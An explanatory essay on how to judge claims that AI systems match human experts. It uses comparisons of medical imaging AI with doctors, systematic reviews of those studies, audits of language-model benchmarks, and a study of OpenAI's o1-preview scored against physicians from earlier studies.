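# What comparisons of medical AI with doctors teach about claims of human-level AI

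## What it means to say an AI matches human experts

A comparison study tests an AI system and human experts on the same kind of task and reports which did better. Medical researchers have published many such studies since the 2010s, often about software that reads X-rays, retinal photographs or pictures of skin. Developers now make similar claims for frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, in law, office work, science, software and forecasting. In all these fields, the claim tends to reach the public as "the AI matches experts", which leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it.

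### The five parts of a claim

A complete claim that an AI matches human experts specifies the system, the people, the tasks, the measure and the conditions. In an invented example, a company announces that its program detects pneumonia on chest X-rays as well as radiologists do. In the complete version of this claim, the system is version 2 of the program, working alone and reading each film once. The people are four hospital radiologists. The tasks are 80 films from one hospital's archive, 40 from patients with pneumonia and 40 from patients without it. The measure is sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom a test or a reader correctly flags. The conditions are that the program and the radiologists see only the film. The program finds 34 of the 40 pneumonias, or 85%, and the radiologists average 84%.

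Each further row of this table changes one part of that claim and leaves the other four alone. All the figures are invented.

| Part changed | Program | Radiologists | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 84% | Program matches |
| System: it flags a film if any of five readings flags it | 95% | 84% | Program ahead |
| People: the best of the four instead of their average | 85% | 93% | Program behind |
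| Tasks: films from a different hospital | 72% | 84% | Program behind |
| Measure: specificity instead of sensitivity | 70% | 90% | Program behind |
| Conditions: radiologists also get the patient's history | 85% | 94% | Program behind |

Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the reader correctly clears. Studies have to report it alongside sensitivity, because a program that flags every film has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. The five-readings version in the table very likely produced extra false alarms in reaching its 95% sensitivity.

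With frontier AI, even the system being tested is hard to define. A chatbot is a model plus instructions, search, other tools and sometimes further models. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends testing the whole system, since that is what people use. It acknowledges a drawback, which is that a model then gains or loses "intelligence" when the software around it changes. It also warns that the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task, so a claim should say how many attempts the system had and which of them counted.

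Two frameworks from that same company differ on which people an AI should be compared with. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares a system with adults who already have the relevant skill, and rates it "competent" at the 50th percentile of that group and "expert" at the 90th. Burnell and colleagues prefer a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system could beat the median of that sample at reading contracts and still fall well short of the median lawyer. Beating either median would support a headline about human-level performance.

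Whoever claims that an AI matches human experts usually also picks the tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to adjudicate claims about general AI, argues that a performance result is only as general as its task set, which the claimant can widen or narrow afterwards. It adds that a claimant's choice of benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) is not evidence that the result is false.

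The best measurement of how much test conditions matter comes from outside medicine. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put the same 960 questions about images to 20 AI models and to people under four viewing conditions. Thirteen of the models beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, but only six beat people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Most participants were recruited online and none had to be a specialist, so the size of the effect may not carry over to doctors or lawyers. The paper also found a more general problem with reporting. Of 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this kind, 52 gave no human score and only one stated a time limit for the people tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, calls on developers to give the human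 statistics with their uncertainty and to report any important difference between the test the people took and the test the AI took.

### Where the cases and the human scores come from

To score anyone, researchers need a reference standard, a method whose answer they treat as correct. *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, defines it as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the disease (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015). It reserves the term "gold standard" for a method without error, which few diseases have. For the pneumonia films, the reference standard might be a CT scan or the majority opinion of three other radiologists. If it is the majority opinion, the program's score measures agreement with radiologists as much as detection of pneumonia.

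A retrospective study, such as the pneumonia example, uses records or questions whose outcomes were already known when the study began. In a prospective study, the researchers fix their method first and then collect cases as they arise. This takes longer but gives them less opportunity to choose, knowingly or not, cases that suit the system.

External validation means testing a system on data from a place or time that played no part in building it. Randomly splitting one hospital's films into training and test sets does not meet this standard. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, a paper on how the US Food and Drug Administration reviews such software, explains that films from one site resemble each other more than films from different sites do, so the test understates how much real conditions vary. Even a sound external result has limits, because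 Bossuyt and colleagues note that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. The frequency of disease among the cases also directly affects some other scores.

For frontier AI, the nearest equivalent of a leaky split is contamination, where test questions or their answers appear in a model's training data or search results. A developer who trains a model on much of the public internet may have trained it on the test questions too. Burnell and colleagues therefore want private test sets and an independent party to audit both the tasks and the results.

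A human baseline is the human result against which an AI score is judged, together with the way researchers obtained it. A concurrent baseline comes from the same study as the AI score, with the same cases and graders for people and AI. A historical baseline comes from an earlier study, whose graders, conditions or cases may have been different. The two can differ widely. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' own participants reached 60.6% under the most favourable condition. A model scoring 80% would be well below the historical figure and well above the new one. Both figures may be correct, because the new participants answered a sample of the questions, in a simplified format, on a screen of fixed size where some of the details may have been too small to see.

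### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

Many comparison studies conclude that the AI and the experts did not differ significantly. Researchers usually test this by assuming that there is no true difference and calculating how improbable their data would then be. If the data are improbable enough, they reject the assumption. If not, they have only failed to reject it, which is much weaker than confirming it. Halsey (2025) explains to biologists in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a p-value can count against the hypothesis of no effect but never in its favour. A small study will often find no significant difference because it has too little data to detect one.

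The pneumonia example shows how little such a result can contain. Say the four radiologists found 37, 35, 33 and 29 of the 40 pneumonias. That makes 134 out of 160, or 83.75%, against the program's 85%. For each film, score the program 1 for a find and 0 for a miss, then subtract the share of the four radiologists who found the pneumonia. A film that the program found and half the radiologists missed gives +0.5. A film that it missed and all four found gives −1. Suppose the 40 differences are these:

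| Difference on a film | +0.75 | +0.5 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of films | 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The average is 0.0125, a lead of 1.25 percentage points for the program. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the films scatter around that average, is 0.42. Dividing it by the square root of 40 gives a standard error of 0.067. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the average, from −12 to +15 points. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of a study. Out of every thousand pneumonias, the program would find about 150 more than the radiologists at the upper end of this interval and miss about 120 more at the lower end. "No significant difference" would be an accurate report of these data, even though they are compatible with both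 a clear win and a clear loss for the AI.

Researchers can instead fix a non-inferiority margin before the study, which is the largest shortfall they would still accept. Axelsson (2025) sets out the logic for trials of treatments in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, and it applies directly to comparisons of AI with doctors. If the margin is 5 points, the program counts as non-inferior only when the whole interval lies above −5. An interval reaching down to −12 fails. With the same small lead and the same scatter, the company would need about 180 films with pneumonia to pass. A claim of equivalence is stricter because both ends of the interval must lie inside the margin. Axelsson writes that there is no rule of thumb for choosing the margin, and that researchers should justify it by the size of loss that would matter. He also describes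 how standards can slip gradually. If treatment B is slightly worse than A but within the margin, and C is slightly worse than B, C may be unacceptably worse than A. The same could happen with successive versions of an AI model if each is tested only against the version before.

The interval from −12 to +15 is, if anything, too narrow, because it reflects only chance in which films were included. These four radiologists ranged from 29 to 37 finds, and another four might have averaged several points more or less. *Regulatory considerations* states that for a result to hold for readers and patients in general, the analysis must account for variation in both. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study with 17 radiologists, cites a recommendation of at least four readers and preferably more. The 81 imaging studies reviewed in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*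 (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) had a median of four experts.

The interval would also look narrower than it should if an analyst counted every reading as an independent observation. Four radiologists and 40 films give 160 comparisons with the program, and treating them as independent gives an interval from −7 to +9. They are not independent, because a hard film is hard for all four readers. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a pooled analysis of studies on lung nodules, warns that its own intervals are probably too narrow for a similar reason. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the standard formula, the one applied to the 40 films above, for AI evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. It recommends Bayesian and other methods that are more reliable at that size. The ends of the pneumonia interval are therefore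 approximate, and 40 films are too few to be informative with any formula.

Intervals in real studies can be wide. *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification* used archived images from heart-surgery patients, and only 29 cases were negative by the reference standard. One expert's specificity was 65.5%, with an interval from 47.3% to 80.1%. An AI with a specificity of either 50% or 78% would have fallen within that interval.

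### Four claims that are often run together

The weakest claim is that the AI can do the task at least once. A single success makes this true, even if the developer made 500 attempts and published only the good one. That is enough for some purposes, such as proving an open conjecture, where a correct proof is valuable no matter how many attempts failed first, but it is nearly useless in a clinic.

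Most comparison studies aim to show something stronger, that the AI equals the average expert on a test. An average can hide uneven performance. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) imagines a chess computer that beats a world champion and then loses to an amateur, and doubts that "good at chess" would describe it. He argues more broadly that a score depends on the test as much as on the system. For example, two systems that both score 99% may differ greatly in ability if the questions were too easy.

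To show that an AI matches experts at work, researchers have to test both on ordinary cases, with the information, interruptions and follow-up that the job involves. Laboratory studies often remove these on purpose. Readers may see only the image, in a set to which researchers have added extra diseased cases. *Regulatory considerations* states that such designs are meant to isolate the effect of an AI aid and do not measure how well clinicians perform in practice. When an AI beats doctors under those conditions, the doctors were working without much of what they normally use.

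Testing the claim that using the AI improves outcomes for patients, clients or projects requires comparing people who have the system with people who do not. Matching experts is neither necessary nor sufficient for improving outcomes. A program that is worse than a radiologist overall may still catch cancers that the radiologist tends to miss, while one that is equally good won't improve outcomes if doctors ignore it or if the treatment would have been the same anyway.

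In 1991, Fryback and Thornbury proposed six levels of efficacy for sorting such evidence in radiology. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of them to commercial products: technical feasibility, stand-alone accuracy, effect on the radiologist's diagnosis, effect on treatment, patient outcomes, and costs to society. *Beyond Accuracy*, a review of tests for infectious disease, summarises the original argument as being that each level is necessary but none is sufficient alone. The levels correspond only loosely to the four claims, since none is about equality with a doctor. But they separate accuracy from benefit, a distinction often missing from claims about frontier AI.

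### Why medicine is a useful precedent

Medicine has many comparison studies and, more unusually, agreed tools for grading them. Nagendran and colleagues used PROBAST, a set of 20 questions about participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis, to rate studies' risk of bias. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) added 18 new or modified items to the STARD reporting checklist, including some on how researchers handled their datasets. But checklists don't guarantee full reporting. After the first STARD list appeared in 2003, studies reported on average only 1.4 more of its items, according to Bossuyt and colleagues.

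Medical researchers have also tested some early claims in randomised trials. Nagendran and colleagues describe one in China, in which 350 children attending eye clinics were randomly assigned to be assessed for cataracts by either an AI platform or senior consultants. In an earlier, non-randomised test, the AI had been right on 98% of diagnoses and 93% of treatment recommendations. In the trial, it was right on 87% and 71%, compared with 99% and 97% for the consultants. The AI was faster, taking 2.8 minutes to deliver a diagnosis compared with the consultants' 8.5, and its patients were slightly more satisfied.

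## Reviews that audited the published comparisons

The cataract trial exposed a drop in accuracy in one product, but judging the published comparisons as a whole requires a systematic review, in which researchers search databases by a fixed method, keep every study that meets stated criteria and rate them all in the same way. Two teams did such reviews of medical imaging studies that used deep learning, a technique in which a program learns from labelled images which features matter. Both searches ended in June 2019, so the reviews drew on much of the same literature. One team mainly wanted to know how accurate the AI and the professionals had been, while the other wanted to know how well researchers had run the studies and what they had claimed.

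### From 82 studies to 14

Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases*, found 82 studies that compared AI with health-care professionals on medical images. Of these, 69 gave enough data to calculate accuracy and 25 included external validation. Only 14 of those 25 tested the AI and the professionals on the same images. When the images differ, a gap in accuracy could mean that one side read better or that it had easier cases.

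For those 14 studies, the pooled results were almost identical. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| | Deep learning | Health professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.0% (83.0 to 90.2) | 86.4% (79.9 to 91.0) |
| Specificity | 92.5% (85.1 to 96.4) | 90.5% (80.6 to 95.7) |

Liu and colleagues call this performance "equivalent", but they give no margin for equivalence in their abstract, and the intervals are wide enough to allow a real difference. If the two sensitivities were independent, the professionals' true sensitivity could be anywhere from 6 points higher than the AI's to 7 points lower. That range is rough because the professionals and the AI read the same samples, so their sensitivities may not be independent.

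The figures also come from the most accurate set of results in each study, and the best of several scores is partly due to luck. Suppose a company tests three versions of a pneumonia program on three separate sets of 40 films showing pneumonia, and each version truly finds 85% of cases. The best of the three scores will average nearly 90%. Picking the best result favours whichever side has more results to pick from. That will often be the AI, since a team can easily run many versions of a program over the same images.

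Paul Leeson, an Oxford cardiologist who also founded an AI company, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at the effectiveness of AI* that the reviewers had to combine completely different medical problems and types of image. Aggarwal, Sounderajah and colleagues (2021) had the same problem in *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging*, which covered a larger collection of 503 studies, many with no human comparison. For pneumonia on chest X-rays, their pooled specificity was 71.6%, with an interval from 48.0% to 95.3%. Chance explained almost none of the variation between those studies, and an average of results that far apart is a poor guide to any particular program. Aggarwal and colleagues also warn that the wide variation in methods can lead to overestimates of accuracy.

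Liu and colleagues name the shortage of externally validated, same-sample studies as a major finding of their review, and caution that poor reporting limits how far anyone can interpret the accuracy figures. The University of Birmingham's press release, *Artificial intelligence may be as effective as health professionals at diagnosing disease* (2019), repeats these cautions and adds that only four studies gave the professionals the extra clinical information they would normally have. Its title still refers to diagnosing disease, although most of the professionals had read images without that information. Franz Kiraly, a statistician at University College London, told the Science Media Centre that the real story was that "the general standard of evaluating performance of AI is shoddy".

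In the same collection of comments, the geneticist David Curtis dismissed too much of the research. He compared the 14 studies with the more than 20,000 articles that the team had gone through, and concluded that almost all published studies of AI for medical imaging could be safely ignored. But the 20,000 were search results, and the team was looking only for comparisons with professionals, so an article it set aside might have been a sound study of something else. It is fairer to compare the 14 with the 82 studies that the team included, which makes the usable share about one in six.

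### What 81 abstracts claimed

Nagendran and colleagues included only studies that had at least one expert among the human readers and whose readers had not helped set the reference standard. The 81 non-randomised studies that met these criteria were therefore better than some of the literature. The reviewers then compared the researchers' methods with what they said about their work.

| Feature | Studies out of 81 |
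|---|---|
| Prospective | 9 |
| Tested in a real clinical setting | 6 |
| Reported a sample size calculation | 14 |
| High overall risk of bias | 58 |
| Data publicly available | 4 |
| Code available | 6 |
| Abstract claimed performance at least comparable to clinicians | 61 |
| Abstract said that further prospective trials were needed | 9 |
| Discussion called for further prospective studies or trials | 31 |
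| Discussion said the algorithm was ready for clinical use | 7 |

Of the 61 favourable abstracts, 23 called the AI superior, 13 called it comparable or better, and 25 called it comparable. Only nine studies in the set were prospective, so at least 52 of the 61 abstracts must describe retrospective work. By the same reasoning, at least 38 come from studies at high risk of bias. None of the 23 abstracts claiming superiority mentioned that prospective trials were still needed. Seven studies declared an algorithm ready for the clinic, but only two of them had tested it prospectively in a real-world setting.

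Commercial marketing is probably not the main cause, since academic sources alone funded 47 of the studies and companies alone funded nine. Only two abstracts reported that the AI was not superior. A review of published papers cannot show whether AI seldom did worse than the clinicians or researchers seldom published such results.

A rating of "high risk of bias" means that a study's methods left room for systematic error, not that anyone found one. Most of the problems were in the analysis. Studies had too few participants, left some of them out, used unsuitable measures or did not account for overfitting, in which a program learns quirks of its own dataset that do not hold elsewhere. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings involve judgement and that the tool they used was designed for conventional prediction models. They also note in the field's defence that deep learning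 had become mainstream only in 2014, that a prospective study takes at least a year or two, and that abstracts have word limits. These points partly explain why there were so few trials, but not why so few authors mentioned the lack of them.

### How each weakness can move a result

These reviews found four kinds of fault in the published comparisons: weak human baselines, unrealistic tasks, selective test sets and retrospective data. Not all of these faults favour the AI.

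Using only a few readers mostly makes a comparison noisier. In the pneumonia example, the program found 34 of the 40 pneumonias and the four radiologists found between 29 and 37. The program would have been 12.5 percentage points ahead in a study that recruited only the weakest radiologist, and 7.5 points behind in one that recruited only the strongest. Adding less experienced readers, by contrast, biases the comparison in the program's favor. If two trainees join the four radiologists and each finds 26 pneumonias, the human average falls from 84% to 77.5%, and the program's lead grows from about 1 point to 7.5. Nagendran and colleagues found that 45 of the 81 studies included non-experts. In 41 of those, the researchers also gave separate figures for the experts, so anyone checking the study could usually compare the program with the experts alone.

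Whether AI appears to match doctors can depend on which doctors it is compared with. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* pooled 83 studies of generative AI, most often GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. The AI was 15.8 percentage points less accurate than expert physicians. Against non-experts the difference was 0.6 points, which was not significant. The non-expert result could easily be summarized as "AI diagnoses as well as physicians", but that would misstate the result for experts. It is also weak evidence that AI equals non-experts, because the interval around the difference runs about 15 points to either side of zero.

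Unrealistic tasks usually handicap the doctors. In 33 of Nagendran and colleagues' 81 studies, readers had no clinical information except the image, which puts a doctor at a disadvantage but not a program that only uses images. But doctors can also perform better in a laboratory than in practice, because they have no queue of patients and know that someone will mark their answers. Laboratory studies can also miss an advantage of the AI. A program that is no more accurate than a radiologist but much faster might still be worth having, yet only 18 of the studies timed both sides. Neither review team measured how large these effects were.

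Selective test sets can change which reader scores higher even if every reader's ability stays the same. Among the studies with a yes-or-no outcome, the median test set had the disease in 44% of cases, far more than a screening clinic would see for most conditions. On such a test set, a hypothetical program with 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity would be right 89.4% of the time, and a doctor with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would be right 88.4% of the time. If only 2% of cases had the disease, the program would be right 85.2% of the time and the doctor 94.7%. When the measure is overall accuracy, a test set with a high rate of disease therefore favours the reader who flags more patients. In 1,000 patients at the lower rate, the program would find 19 of the 20 who are ill and wrongly flag 147 healthy people, while the doctor would find 16 and wrongly flag 49. Which of them did better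 depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

Test cases can also resemble the training cases too closely, which helps only the AI. Nagendran and colleagues counted 35 studies that validated an algorithm on a separate dataset from another place, another period or both. Another 37 did not, and 29 of those split a single dataset into parts.

Retrospective data let researchers make some choices after seeing the answers. A program usually assigns each image a score, and the team sets a cut-off above which the score counts as positive. Setting it after looking at the results favours the AI, because the team can pick the best cut-off for those particular cases, while the doctors' decisions are already fixed. Incomplete records have a less predictable effect. If the patients with missing outcomes were the difficult ones, leaving them out makes both the AI and the doctors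 look better. A team using archived data could avoid the cut-off problem by fixing its analysis in advance, so a retrospective design is more a warning sign than a fault in itself.

### The same faults in tests of language models

Researchers in natural language understanding (NLU) have also audited their own field. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined benchmarks on which AI systems had outscored humans. Its main example was SuperGLUE, a set of ten reading and reasoning tasks. The best systems beat the human baseline on six of them. Those systems were specialised models that are now outdated, and ChatGPT was then scoring below people on several of the same tasks, but the human baselines are still instructive.

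On almost every SuperGLUE task, people answered only a small part of the test that the systems answered in full. For BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the human score of 89.0% came from 100 questions, about 3% of the test set. With so few questions, the score's margin of error is about 6 points either way, which is larger than the 3.4-point lead of the best system shown. Because the sample was random, its small size makes the comparison less precise but doesn't bias it towards either the people or the systems.

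Other faults did favour the systems. The people who set the baseline for one reading task earned an average of $3.60 an hour, so they probably didn't do their best work. Some answer keys were wrong. One BoolQ question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The passage explains that it is fine, but the answer marked correct is "true". A careful human reader loses the mark, while a system trained on similar data may have learned the quirks of the people who wrote the key. At least one fault helped the humans, although Declerck and colleagues do not count it as a fault. On most tasks the human score was the majority vote of several workers, which tends to beat a typical worker answering alone.

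*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the closest equivalent to the medical reviews. Twenty-nine experts read 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024. They recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring method and its creators' claims. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only tasks constructed for testing. In 12.3% of cases, the creators used whatever data were easiest to get, and another 27.0% did so for part of the benchmark. These percentages are approximate. When pairs of reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

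Most of the medical faults therefore recur in language-model testing, where artificial tasks and conveniently chosen cases are at least as common as they were in imaging. Human baselines are worse than in the medical studies. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks came with a comparison to humans, and in the audit of 101 image benchmarks by Kang and colleagues, 27.7% of the reports gave a human score without the number of people behind it. Nagendran and colleagues were able to count the experts in the studies they reviewed. A benchmark without a human score can still rank models against each other, which is what most of its users want. The missing score becomes a problem when someone wants to claim parity with humans and has to take a figure from elsewhere.

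Contamination is the most serious of the newer problems, though testing an X-ray program at a new hospital largely avoids it. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from earlier benchmarks and 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources, which raises the odds that a model was trained on the questions. In an experiment that Declerck and colleagues cite, BART, an early language model, had an accuracy of 76% on one set of questions, but below 2% on those where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data.

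Bean and colleagues describe a subtler problem with exams, using the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score does not predict how a model will do with awkward ones. Other faults can make the AI look worse than it is. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, such as a structured data file, and a model that solves the problem but gets the format wrong may lose the mark.

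AI benchmarks often test for concepts whose definitions are disputed, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", a problem that imaging researchers mostly avoid. They may argue over whether a particular film shows pneumonia, but they broadly agree on what pneumonia is. Of the benchmarks whose creators defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a definition that other researchers contest. If a model beats humans on a reasoning benchmark of this kind, the result may be sound for the questions asked and still leave open whether the model reasons better than they do.

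Bean and colleagues looked only at conference papers, not at benchmarks that companies publish themselves. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) fills a small part of that gap. It compared three frontier developers' reports from spring 2025 with the *STREAM (ChemBio)* standard, which among other things requires developers to state the number and qualifications of the people behind any human baseline. It found that the reports differed noticeably from the standard, with industry-wide weaknesses in providing example questions and in documenting the conditions used to elicit a model's best performance. Three reports on chemical and biological risks are too few to characterise the industry's claims about law or office work.

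### Weak evidence for a claim that may be true

None of these audits retested an AI system against experts under better conditions. They can show that a study's methods left room for error, and sometimes in which direction, but almost never how large the error would be. Someone who learns that a comparison is at high risk of bias should return to roughly what they believed before reading it. Concluding that the AI is worse than the experts would require separate evidence.

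The medical reviews give two reasons to resist that conclusion. First, the AI still did about as well as the professionals in the 14 studies that Liu and colleagues pooled, all of which had passed two tests that most of the 82 studies had failed. This is only partly reassuring, because the tests did not address the professionals' usual lack of clinical information. Second, poor methods do not always produce results that favor the AI. Most of the 83 studies in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* were at high risk of bias, yet together they found that generative AI performed well below experts.

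Missing documentation calls for similar restraint. Kang and colleagues point out that the human tests behind the benchmarks they audited may have been careful, even though nobody can now reconstruct them from the reports. Some of the published human scores were meant only to show that people could solve the tasks. In those cases, the fault lies with whoever later used the scores as the threshold for superhuman performance.

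Audits also go out of date. The medical ones cover studies published by mid-2019, and Bean and colleagues' audit covers benchmarks from 2024 and earlier. Their findings are a good reason to check new claims for the same faults, but a fault counts against a new study only if the check finds it there.

Declerck and colleagues apply this reasoning to their own paper. They describe many ways in which the benchmarks favoured machines, and conclude that there was no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman. They add that, without results from properly designed comparisons, they "cannot even claim the opposite", that humans were still better.

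## AI scores set against human results from earlier studies

Recruiting experts is the expensive part of a comparison study, so teams often give a model a test that people have already taken and use the published human score as a historical baseline. This lets them compare a new model with hundreds of doctors or lawyers within days of its release. However, the gap between the two scores reflects everything else that changed between the human test and the model's, as well as any difference in ability.

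The participants in the earlier studies may have been trainees, or specialists in another field. They may have had little reason to try hard, and only an hour for work that a model can do without a time limit. Medical advice and the information people can look up also change from year to year. Models tend to write longer answers than people, which matters when graders use a rubric, a list of scored items for marking an open-ended answer.

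Graders also differ in how strictly they mark. Suppose one pair of graders gives 60% to answers that a more generous pair would give 70%. If the strict pair marked the doctors in 2023 and the generous pair marks the model in 2025, the model will lead by 10 points even if its answers are no better. Collecting more answers would not reduce this error, and the usual confidence interval does not include it.

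### Six experiments on one family of models

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, relied heavily on human results from earlier studies. The paper, published in *Science* in April 2026, reports six experiments on OpenAI's o1 models. Five used o1-preview, a September 2024 version that OpenAI has long since replaced. The 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, and a later revision claimed superhuman performance in every experiment. The *Science* version drops the word "superhuman", but its abstract still states that the model outperformed physician baselines in all experiments.

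| Experiment | Model | Doctors | Source of the doctors' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of 143 published cases | Correct diagnosis on the list in 78.3% | Behind the model on 101 shared cases | Earlier study |
| Written reasoning about 20 simulated patients | 78 of 80 answers perfect | Senior doctors 28 of 80, trainees 16 of 72 | Earlier study |
| Management of 5 cases | Median score 89% | 34% | Earlier study |
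| Diagnosis of 6 unpublished cases | Median score 97% | 74% | Earlier study |
| Probability estimates for 5 cases | Similar to GPT-4 | Far more scattered | Earlier study |
| Diagnosis of 76 emergency patients, at triage | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% | Same study |

The 143 published cases are diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each one, o1-preview wrote a differential, which is a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The correct diagnosis came first in 52% of cases. The paper also reports a figure of 97.9%, which includes lists that had only something very close or potentially helpful. The model was also asked which tests to order next, and two doctors judged its choice correct in 87.5% of 136 cases by comparing it with what the patient's own doctors had done. There is therefore no score for other doctors attempting the same task.

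Graders scored the simulated patient cases on a ten-point scale for how well a doctor documents clinical reasoning, and o1-preview scored far higher than the doctors. In the same cases, its lists of possible diagnoses included a median of 92% of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions that a doctor should consider from the start. But that was not significantly more than senior doctors or trainees included.

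The six unpublished cases come from a 1990s study of diagnostic software, and researchers have kept them private so that no model can memorise them. On these cases, the model led doctors without AI by an estimated 20.2 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 40.9. GPT-4 had earlier beaten the same doctors by 16 points, with an interval from 2 to 30, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The newer model's lead was larger but not statistically significant, probably in part because the team ran it only once on each case and GPT-4 three times, and six answers are too few to show much in either direction.

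In the probability experiment, the models and a baseline group of 553 clinicians estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test result. In a case about restricted blood flow to the heart, the reference probability after a positive test was between 2% and 11%. The preprint gives median estimates of 70% for clinicians, 69% for GPT-4 and 11% for o1-preview. In a case about urinary tract infection, the reference was at most 8.3%, and o1-preview's median of 90% was further off than the clinicians' 80%. The claim "outperformed in all experiments" is therefore true of this experiment overall, but not of every case in it.

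Published cases may have been in the training data for OpenAI's o1-preview, a problem known as contamination. That data ended in October 2023, so the team compared the model's accuracy on cases from before and after that date. It was 79.8% before and 73.5% after, a difference that was not significant (P = 0.59). Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of machine learning at the University of Surrey, concluded in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that contamination was unlikely but that only a prospective study could exclude it. The check is weaker evidence than his conclusion suggests, because the percentages imply only 109 earlier cases and 34 later ones. With so few, a rough 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a 10-point improvement on the later cases to a 23-point drop, so contamination could have added a good deal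 to the score without being detected.

### How 89% came to face 34%

The management scores attracted the most attention. The cases describe real, de-identified patients and ask open questions about what to do next. The doctors' 34% comes from Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a randomised trial designed to test whether doctors answered better with GPT-4 than with their usual references. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher. Brodeur and colleagues later gave the same five cases to o1-preview and used the doctors without GPT-4 as one of their baselines.

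| | Doctors without AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the answers | November 2023 to April 2024 | September 2024 or later |
| Answers | 197, from 46 doctors | 15, three per case |
| Time | One hour for up to five cases | No comparable limit |
| Reward | $100 for trainees, $200 for senior doctors | None |
| Graders | Two of a panel of three, who did not know which group an answer came from | Two other doctors, who had only o1-preview's answers to mark |
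| Median score | 34% | 89% |

About three quarters of the doctors in the trial were senior, and most of the rest of the design suited the trial's question. Goh and colleagues assigned doctors to the two groups at random and gave both groups one hour and the same graders, so assignment, time and grading could not explain the difference between the groups. When another team added a new model's score to the comparison, the trial's design could no longer rule out those explanations for a difference between the model and the doctors.

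The rubric is also part of the problem. For each case, a panel of five experts listed every answer it considered reasonable, and graders gave points for each one that appeared. They took nothing off for wrong answers, so a response can gain points by getting longer but can hardly lose any.

In an invented example, a rubric has ten items worth one point each. A doctor names the four steps she would take next, all of them on the list, and scores 40%. A program names 25 steps, of which nine are on the list and 16 are unnecessary, and scores 90%. If graders subtracted half a point for every unnecessary step, the doctor would still score 40%, but the program would score 10%. Neither scheme is obviously right, because some extra tests are harmless and others, such as a spinal tap, are invasive.

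Goh and colleagues wrote that a higher score on their rubric means a more comprehensive answer, but that there is no cut-off for good care, so a score of 40% is neither a pass nor a fail. The 34% therefore does not mean that doctors mismanaged two thirds of their cases. The team defended its approach by saying that several licensing exams also give credit without penalties. It also capped the points for each question to reward appropriate answers over exhaustive ones.

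The physician Allen Li focused on the rubric in a critique that *Science* published as an online letter and he reprinted as *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*. In the example rubric he examined, one question about unexplained weight loss has 22 scored items worth 19 points in total. A CT scan of the abdomen earns one point, and so does asking whether the patient can afford food. Li acknowledges as an exception another question that gives zero for clinically wrong choices of antibiotic. He also points to o1-preview's test plan for a patient in the published puzzles who turned out to have Crohn's disease. The plan proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and four specialist consultations. Graders rated the plan "helpful", one step below the top mark.

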